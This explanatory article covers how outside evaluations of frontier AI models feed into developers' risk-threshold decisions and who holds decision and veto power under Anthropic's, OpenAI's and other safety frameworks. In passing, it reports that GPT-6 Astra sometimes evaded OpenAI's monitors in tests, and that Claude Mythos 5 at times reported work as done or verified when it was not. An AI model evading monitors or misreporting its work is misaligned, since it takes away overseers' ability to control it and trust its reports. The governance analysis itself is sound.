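# Who decides whether outside test results cross an AI developer's risk thresholds

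## What are external evaluations and risk thresholds?

In AI safety, an external evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of its developer's safety claims, by someone outside the company. The models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, built by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. External evaluators mainly check for a few grave dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer systems on its own. Their findings bear on whether the developer should release the model and with what precautions, but the developer rather than the evaluator usually makes that decision, under rules the developer wrote.

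Developers set out those rules in safety frameworks, which are public policies on severe risks from their models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

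Most frameworks turn on risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two for each danger it tracks, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release; one that reaches Critical needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

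1. It can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity level, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
2. It can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Neither condition contains a number, so somebody has to judge how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Biology requires a similar judgment, because the first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

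### Where the arrangement came from

Outside testing began slightly before any developer had published a risk threshold for the results to cross. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI models act on their own, lists its first evaluation in partnership with developers as taking place in March 2023, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has given outsiders early versions of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4.

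METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them afterwards. The Seoul commitments also covered external evaluation. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

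Since those early documents, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks, so some legal requirements now apply to what began as a voluntary practice. In February 2026, Anthropic also split its policy in two. For each threshold, the policy now includes a plan that the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

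### From test to release

Several separate judgments come between testing a model and releasing it. The usual order is test, result, interpretation, threshold determination, safeguards, and release decision. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example because the company publicly described most of these steps in less than four weeks in August and September 2026.

OpenAI's framework requires automated tests on every model it covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a risk threshold. If there is too little evidence, the company can order slower and more expensive work, such as expert probing, laboratory studies or assessments by outside bodies. One of the tests for Astra was ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports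 a score of 100%.

A perfect score might reflect great skill, or it might mean that the test material was in the model's training data. OpenAI worried about the second possibility, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened an HTML file. Tests can also miss abilities that better tools or prompts would reveal, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

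The next step is the threshold determination, the formal judgment that a model has or has not crossed a risk threshold. Test scores inform this judgment but don't settle it; OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold, making Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

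Once a model is found to have crossed a threshold, attention shifts from what it can do to what could still go wrong with protections in place. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of those in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to get a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested these measures. Some of the restrictions applied to internal deployment, the use of a model within the company that built it, which often begins well before public release.

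OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified one. In August 2026, the journalist Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

The last decision is whether to release the model to customers or the public. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and released it on 3 September. The announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), reported that Astra sometimes succeeded in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that the model was otherwise less prone than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold. Crossing it raises the standard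 of protection that the developer has set for itself, and the developer then judges whether it has met that standard.

### What outsiders do, and who they are

Company staff carry out most of this work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess capabilities in one stage and safeguards in another. According to the Forum, outsiders can complement those teams but do not replace them. What outsiders contribute depends heavily on what they are asked to examine.

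A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards limiting it. For example, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It ran the tests with cyber safeguards disabled and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. OpenAI has also given some evaluators "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful.

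In tests of safeguards, by contrast, the protections stay on and the evaluator tries to get round them. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. If the public version of a model refuses every question about pathogens, that is a good sign for its safeguards, but the underlying model may still have crossed a biological threshold.

Other evaluators review the developer's written reasoning and may run no tests. Sometimes they look only at method. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran experiments to see whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to external assessors over several weeks. It changed the experiments in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

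A broader review covers the whole argument that a model, or a set of models, is safe enough. Anthropic makes that argument in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the level of catastrophic risk from its models. Each report covers the evidence on capabilities, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, whether the company thinks it has crossed any thresholds, and whether the benefits justify the risks. (A system card, by contrast, accompanies the release of a particular model.) Anthropic calls external review of these reports an experiment. It asks reviewers to judge whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound, and to explain where they disagree.

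Some outside work helps developers make their own assessments more than it checks them. For example, OpenAI asked a panel of biologists and other specialists to score how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would help a novice through dangerous tasks, then used the scores in its own assessment.

Six bodies do much of the outside work on these risks:

- METR tests how well models carry out long tasks autonomously, and reviews developers' risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.
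- Apollo Research concentrates on deception and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend.
- SecureBio works on biological risks, and produced the Virology Capabilities Test.
- Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
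- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce.

Three of these, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, became embedded evaluators at OpenAI in November 2026, as did the company Goodfire. Their staff work inside OpenAI under the arrangement described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Four different powers

The fact that an outside body tested a model before release does not show how much authority that body had. Four powers are involved, and a body can have one without having the others.

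Anyone can test a model once it is on the market, and METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Before release, an evaluator needs the developer's permission, and the developer decides how much access to give. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "black-box" access, where evaluators send prompts and read the output, from deeper kinds that let them inspect the model's internal workings or retrain it. The paper finds that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, with little accompanying technical information.

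Developers and evaluators share the power to publish, on terms that vary by contract. Contract excerpts that OpenAI disclosed in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing; the company said this was to protect confidential information and check facts. In its September 2026 principles, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before evaluators make them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Anthropic bars the external reviewers of its risk reports from disclosing confidential information but otherwise lets them publish freely, including criticism of the company. The public often first learns of outside findings from the developer's own document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research.

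The developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of the company's leaders makes this decision, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make it. An outside evaluator can reach a different conclusion and may have the right to say so publicly, which could embarrass the company or lead it to change its decision. But the safeguards the framework requires depend on the developer's decision, and the evaluator's disagreement has no formal effect on them.

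The power to stop a release, or veto, also normally rests with the company's leadership. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, internal advisers consider independent expert opinion as one part of the evidence. Anthropic's external reviewers comment on a risk report, but their approval is not required. An evaluator who objects can argue, publish within the terms of the contract, or withdraw. Even the power to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would not be a veto, because a developer can accept that its model has crossed one and still conclude, as OpenAI did with Astra, that the safeguards are good enough to release it.

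## Who makes the decision under the companies' own rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all keep the release decision inside the company. Their safety frameworks differ on who makes it, whether a board or a trust can intervene, and what must happen when an outsider disagrees. Anthropic's policy has detailed rules on outside review, so it is a good example of how far such rules bind a company.

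### Anthropic's executives, board and trust

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, two people decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow from it. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The main document behind their decision is the risk report, which the company's own specialists draft after assessing the risks. Other staff then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic expects that it will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments as well. The two decision-makers receive the draft and the comments.

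The same officer approves decisions on development and release, proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, and interprets its wording where judgment is needed. If the definition of a threshold is ambiguous, the officer can settle the ambiguity while also ruling on the model in question.

The chief executive and the officer don't need the consent of the board of directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to approve a risk report. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved the report, they must promptly send both bodies the report, the decision and the internal feedback.

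There is one exception. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but that its own models add relatively little because competitors' models would pose much of the danger anyway. If this argument, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, which gives each a veto. The rule covers a case where a company could easily talk itself into proceeding. But it leaves a gap, because the policy does not assign the board or the Trust to judge whether the argument played a major role. Executives who concluded that the risk was low in absolute terms would not need anyone's consent.

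The Trust can also generally elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in preparation for selling shares to the public. Trustees who objected to a release could in principle replace those directors, and the new directors could then replace the management, but this would be a slow way to stop a particular model. The co-founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. On that reading, the Trust is a check on executives who act alone, but a much weaker one on founders and staff who agree with each other.

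### What outside reviewers can set in motion

Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must carry out any review the trustees request, and must also brief them regularly. These reviews can be private, so the public might never see their conclusions.

Anthropic still picks the reviewers, in consultation with the board, and the Trust can refuse its choice. The policy sets three tests for them:

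- They need significant experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies, including knowledge of how such evaluations can mislead.
- They need incentives to be candid, which rules out a team that depends entirely on continued work from Anthropic and similar companies.
- Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

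These are sensible protections against a friendly reviewer, but they improve the quality of the advice without ensuring that it affects the decision. Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer must approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, so a full external review can arrive weeks after those two officials have decided. Anthropic intends to "work toward" a process in which the review is complete before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may make that a requirement later.

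The reviewer must judge the report's evidence and reasoning, recommend ways to reduce the risks further, and say whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable and whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements. But the policy does not require Anthropic to accept a recommendation, reopen a decision, or publish a reply. The review works through persuasion and reputation, and the company hopes that reviewers' judgments will "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees.

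Anthropic has firmer duties when a staff member reports a breach of the policy. It must promptly investigate, correct the problem if the report proves sound, and document what it found. If a sound report also involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board. The policy has no procedure for cases where an external reviewer thinks the company followed every rule but reached the wrong conclusion. Roughly once a year, the company also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from that check.

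In the same policy, Anthropic says that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Its own rules give third parties much less authority than that.

### When external review becomes compulsory

Anthropic must complete a full external review only if the Trust requests one or if a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company. Presumably, the reason is that outsiders can examine an almost complete report themselves.

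Under the policy, a report counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks it is. At least 200 employees also see the full text and can complain if they think the public version omits too much.

The judgment about capability is much more closely held. Section 3.6 of the policy applies the label "highly capable" to a model "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automated AI research. That threshold concerns AI that does, or greatly speeds up, the work of AI research and development. The entry for the threshold, in section 1, points back the other way and describes it as "intended to reflect our definition of *highly capable* models". The two definitions therefore lean on each other. Their actual content comes from the two ways in which Anthropic can find the threshold met:

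1. Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
2. The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The circularity matters because the words "if we conclude" make external review compulsory only after Anthropic decides that it has crossed this threshold. That decision is one of the hardest parts of the risk reasoning that the review is supposed to test. If Anthropic wrongly decides that it hasn't crossed the threshold, it has no obligation to let an outsider look for the mistake. The company can also change the definition, as it did in April and July 2026, with the board's approval and in consultation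 with the Trust.

The condition also applies only to the threshold for automated research. If a model crossed the policy's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, the company could redact most of its reasoning about that danger without having to get an external review. The Trust could close this gap by asking for a review, but nobody outside the company has an equivalent right.

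A reader could easily miss these limits because the policy's table of thresholds is simpler. For the automated research threshold, the table lists Anthropic's plans, including risk reports "subject to external review" by at least one credible and disinterested party, but doesn't mention redactions. According to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments found elsewhere, so the rule in section 3.6 is the one that applies.

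In practice, Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. METR reviewed two parts of the company's August 2026 risk report before Anthropic had concluded that the threshold was met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under section 3.6, that opinion could not make the models "highly capable", because only Anthropic's conclusion counts. A voluntary review can also have less generous terms than those in the policy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although the company redacted nothing.

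### The determination of November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the automated research threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the change by comparing successive versions of the company's share prospectus, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said its reasons were the overall pace of its progress and its expectations for future models, not anything it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

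As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the rule on external review is written for models, and Anthropic has concluded that the threshold is met without publicly concluding that any particular model crosses it. On a literal reading, there may still be no "highly capable" model and so no compulsory review, but on a looser reading this determination is exactly the event the rule was meant to catch. The Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of choosing between these readings. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and it removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

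The answer affects more than whether a review happens, because an appendix to the policy also uses the term "highly capable" in Anthropic's conditional promises to slow down. If the company has developed such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A determination about future models fits the phrase "will imminently develop" rather well, but the company would also have to conclude that its competitors were far behind, and it makes that judgment itself.

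Some outsiders had read the evidence the same way a few days earlier. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Cotra has colleagues at METR but wrote independently, relying on METR's public findings and the text of the policy without having seen METR's unredacted report. An outsider can therefore apply the company's definition and reach the same answer first, but under the policy the consequences follow only when the company itself decides that the threshold has been crossed.

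### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025, which the company was revising in August 2026, separates advice from decision more sharply than Anthropic's does. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff responsible for safety, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities, determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do about safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then makes the release decision and accepts the remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice.

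The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors above the executives, can examine the executives' decisions and demand reports. The framework also allows the board to reverse a decision. The committee became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It now belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can require further safeguards or halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

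OpenAI's committee has a broader veto than Anthropic's board and Trust. It can intervene in any release, but a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. Anthropic's board and Trust must consent in advance, but only when the marginal risk argument plays a major role. OpenAI's framework does not guarantee that the committee will hear of an evaluator's worrying result, or that a dissenting evaluator can put its case to the directors.

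OpenAI's obligations towards outsiders are mostly conditional. The company arranges external tests of capabilities or safeguards if it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable testing is available. The Safety Advisory Group may also choose to ask for independent expert opinion. Under OpenAI's version of the marginal risk argument, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework does not require special board approval for this step.

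Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, calls its risk thresholds critical capability levels. It runs "early warning" tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The company can make the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The same requirement also applies to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

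Google DeepMind's framework is vague about which body must approve a release. The February 2025 version gave only internal examples, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, and did not specify which one would decide a given case. An outside finding can feed into the safety case but has no set effect on the approval. One merit of this arrangement is that a release requires approval, whereas OpenAI's committee has to step in to prevent one. An outsider cannot tell from the framework whether the approving council is independent of the people who want the release.

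### The other developers, and how the frameworks compare

The remaining frameworks describe the procedure in less detail. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, receive the evidence with a recommendation and make the final decision. At Amazon, whose framework dates from the same month, evaluations that exceed a threshold go to senior leaders, who must approve the safeguards before deployment. In Meta's February 2025 version, a leadership team can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's August 2025 framework makes named "risk owners" responsible for dealing with particular risks, but is less specific about who gives final approval for a model.

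The companies revise these documents often, so each row of the table applies to the version that it names.

| Framework | Who prepares or recommends | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse the decision | Effect of outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Public commentary; no duty to act on it |
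| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or appointee | Board; Safety and Security Committee | One part of the evidence |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | No separate body specified | May inform the safety case |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | General board oversight | May inform the assessment |
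| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | Senior leaders | No separate body specified | May inform the assessment |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body specified | May inform the assessment |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not clearly specified | No separate body specified | No set effect |

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, made a more systematic comparison in December 2025. Its researchers drew up 65 criteria from established practice in safety-critical industries and applied them to the frameworks of twelve companies. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

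The researchers found that risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is prepared to accept, was one of the most serious gaps. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical tolerance, such as the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills a certain number of people. The researchers also found it unclear who made the final decision and who, if anyone, could veto it. These two gaps make each other worse. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe. If the framework has no number to compare this with, the evaluator cannot show that the company broke its own rules by releasing the model. The evaluator will also struggle to know whom to persuade if nobody clearly holds a veto.

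SaferAI's percentages depend on which criteria it chose and how it weighted them. They measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practice, and they predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are reasonably clear on the narrower question of who makes the final decision. The criticism about vetoes has held up better, because only Anthropic and OpenAI give an identifiable body a specific power to stop a release, and in both cases its members are directors or trustees of the organisation whose model is under review.

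## How does a test result become a finding that a threshold is crossed?

It takes a series of decisions to get from a test score to a finding on whether a model crosses a threshold. One example is a model that Anthropic released in two configurations on 9 June 2026. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. It gave a small number of vetted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

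Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that the company treated the model as having crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

### From the words to a test

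In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the novel-weapons threshold covers a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing an agent to spreading it, without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of such people. According to the footnotes, a "small number" could mean hundreds, and a well-resourced team could be one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

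These notes narrow the meaning but don't specify how much expertise a model has to replace. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", though not in most, and judged that to be below the threshold. Someone could accept those findings and still disagree with the verdict if those few areas were the ones where real weapons programmes get stuck.

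No company can test whether a model crosses this threshold by having a team build a weapon, so it has to choose a stand-in. The strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise about rice. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Three biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

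A model that makes a generalist as good as a specialist comes very close to what the threshold describes. But six pairs is a tiny sample, and a written plan for protecting crops is far from a working weapon. Reviewers also rarely thought the model's ideas were new, and it sometimes carried out plans with flaws it had already detected. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic had no formula for combining these results, so it weighed them by judgment.

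Google's early warnings add a step between the test and the threshold. In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done well enough on cyberattack tasks to pass an "early warning alert threshold". It did not declare that the model had reached the critical capability level, though it thought a revised version might within months. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do about it.

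### Elicitation and baselines

A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic ran many of its weapons tests on an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5. It expected this version to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare the two directly. This version still sometimes considered refusing or holding back, but Anthropic judged this too rare to affect its conclusions.

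Poor elicitation is usually a reason to suspect that a model can do more than its score suggests. Anthropic also used the difficulty of elicitation as a reason to give less weight to impressive results from short exercises. It argued that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both science and language models, so those results might not carry over to ordinary use. That is reasonable for a lone amateur, but less persuasive for a threshold about a team with millions of dollars, which could hire people who know how to use the model. The pairs in the rice exercise looked rather like such a team.

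The choice of baseline can matter just as much. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of image-based questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.221. For a task on designing RNA sequences, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provided a tougher comparison group of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile human at predicting how sequences would perform, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than the best human's. In a chemistry trial, the comparison group was only three chemists with internet access.

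Some thresholds also include their own baselines. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. For automated research, it measures the doubling in pace against both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it down so that the overall pace stayed constant. The same case could count as a crossing if the baseline were a world without AI tools.

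### When a test can no longer show a crossing

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that a higher score adds little information. Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it lacked the skills needed to speed up AI research significantly, but passing them did not show that it had those skills. Mythos 5 beat the top human marks on all but one of the tasks. The remaining task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, and the model passed 85.3% of the complex tests against a mark of 90%. The company therefore no longer uses these tasks to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

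METR had a similar problem when it tested the model from outside. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model made some mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, but it also solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated. METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of Mythos 5 with these tasks and would need to develop more hard tasks.

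The virology test has a milder form of the same problem. The four most recent Claude models that Anthropic compared all scored more than twice the expert average. Beating the experts is still a good reason to keep safeguards against known weapons, but it no longer helps show which model is closest to the novel-weapons threshold.

A saturated test can neither show that a threshold is crossed nor rule it out, and the conclusion then depends on the standard of proof the company applies. Saturation also makes evidence that only the developer has more important. For automated research, the most important evidence about Mythos 5 was the experience of Anthropic's staff, who thought the model was not close to replacing them. The company supported this with a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when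 it wasn't.

These are real failings, but human engineers also sometimes claim to have tested things they haven't, and Anthropic gave no comparable error rate for its staff. The company also withheld some of its measures of research acceleration for competitive reasons. An outside evaluator whose own tests have saturated therefore has little basis for challenging Anthropic's conclusion.

### What happens to outside findings

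METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. Anthropic printed these caveats in full, followed by one sentence of its own: "We interpret this as consistent with our own determination".

That was a fair description, since METR did lean toward the same conclusion. But "consistent with" is a weak claim. METR's task results set no upper bound on the model's capability, so they were also consistent with a more capable model. METR had also relied partly on information from Anthropic, so its agreement was not fully independent. The executive summary omits the caveats and describes METR's testing only as "consistent with this conclusion", so someone who read only the summary would not learn that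 the tests had failed to set an upper bound.

Anthropic disclosed outside evidence that conflicted with its conclusions. In biology, it listed the views of expert testers among the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The testers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic decided that the model's weaknesses outweighed this evidence. Outsiders supplied evidence for both determinations, and Anthropic decided how much weight to give it in each case.

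### Safeguards and comparisons with other models

Anthropic's weapons thresholds don't take safeguards into account, but in practice the company's view of its safeguards affects how it decides whether a model has crossed one. If Anthropic thinks its safeguards keep the risk low, it may "go into less detail" on that question, because less depends on the answer. It did this for known weapons, where it found it hard to be fully confident either way and applied the protections anyway. This saves effort for harder questions, but the public gets no firm finding on whether the model crossed the threshold.

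Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons but added safeguards anyway. New classifiers (automated filters) block advanced biology research on Fable 5, and vetted users can apply for access to the blocked abilities. The company admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could still have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

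Anthropic based its reasoning partly on a comparison with other models on the market. It did not think states were more likely to gain this kind of access to its own model. But a model that is no easier to steal than its rivals can still be more dangerous once stolen. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models, and a relative comparison cannot replace that assessment.

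### The rewritten threshold

The wording of the novel-weapons threshold that Mythos 5 fell short of was two weeks old. Anthropic revised it on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's changelog. The previous wording came from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February.

| | February 2026 wording | Wording since May 2026 |
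|---|---|---|
| What the model must be able to do | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who would use it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| Potential harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI of 2023 |

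The rewrite made the threshold harder to cross by requiring a model to do more for the weapon-makers, but easier by no longer requiring the weapon to be so much worse than COVID-19. There is a sensible case for the change. Plenty of useful scientific software could "significantly help" an expert team, so the old phrase was a poor guide to when the danger becomes serious.

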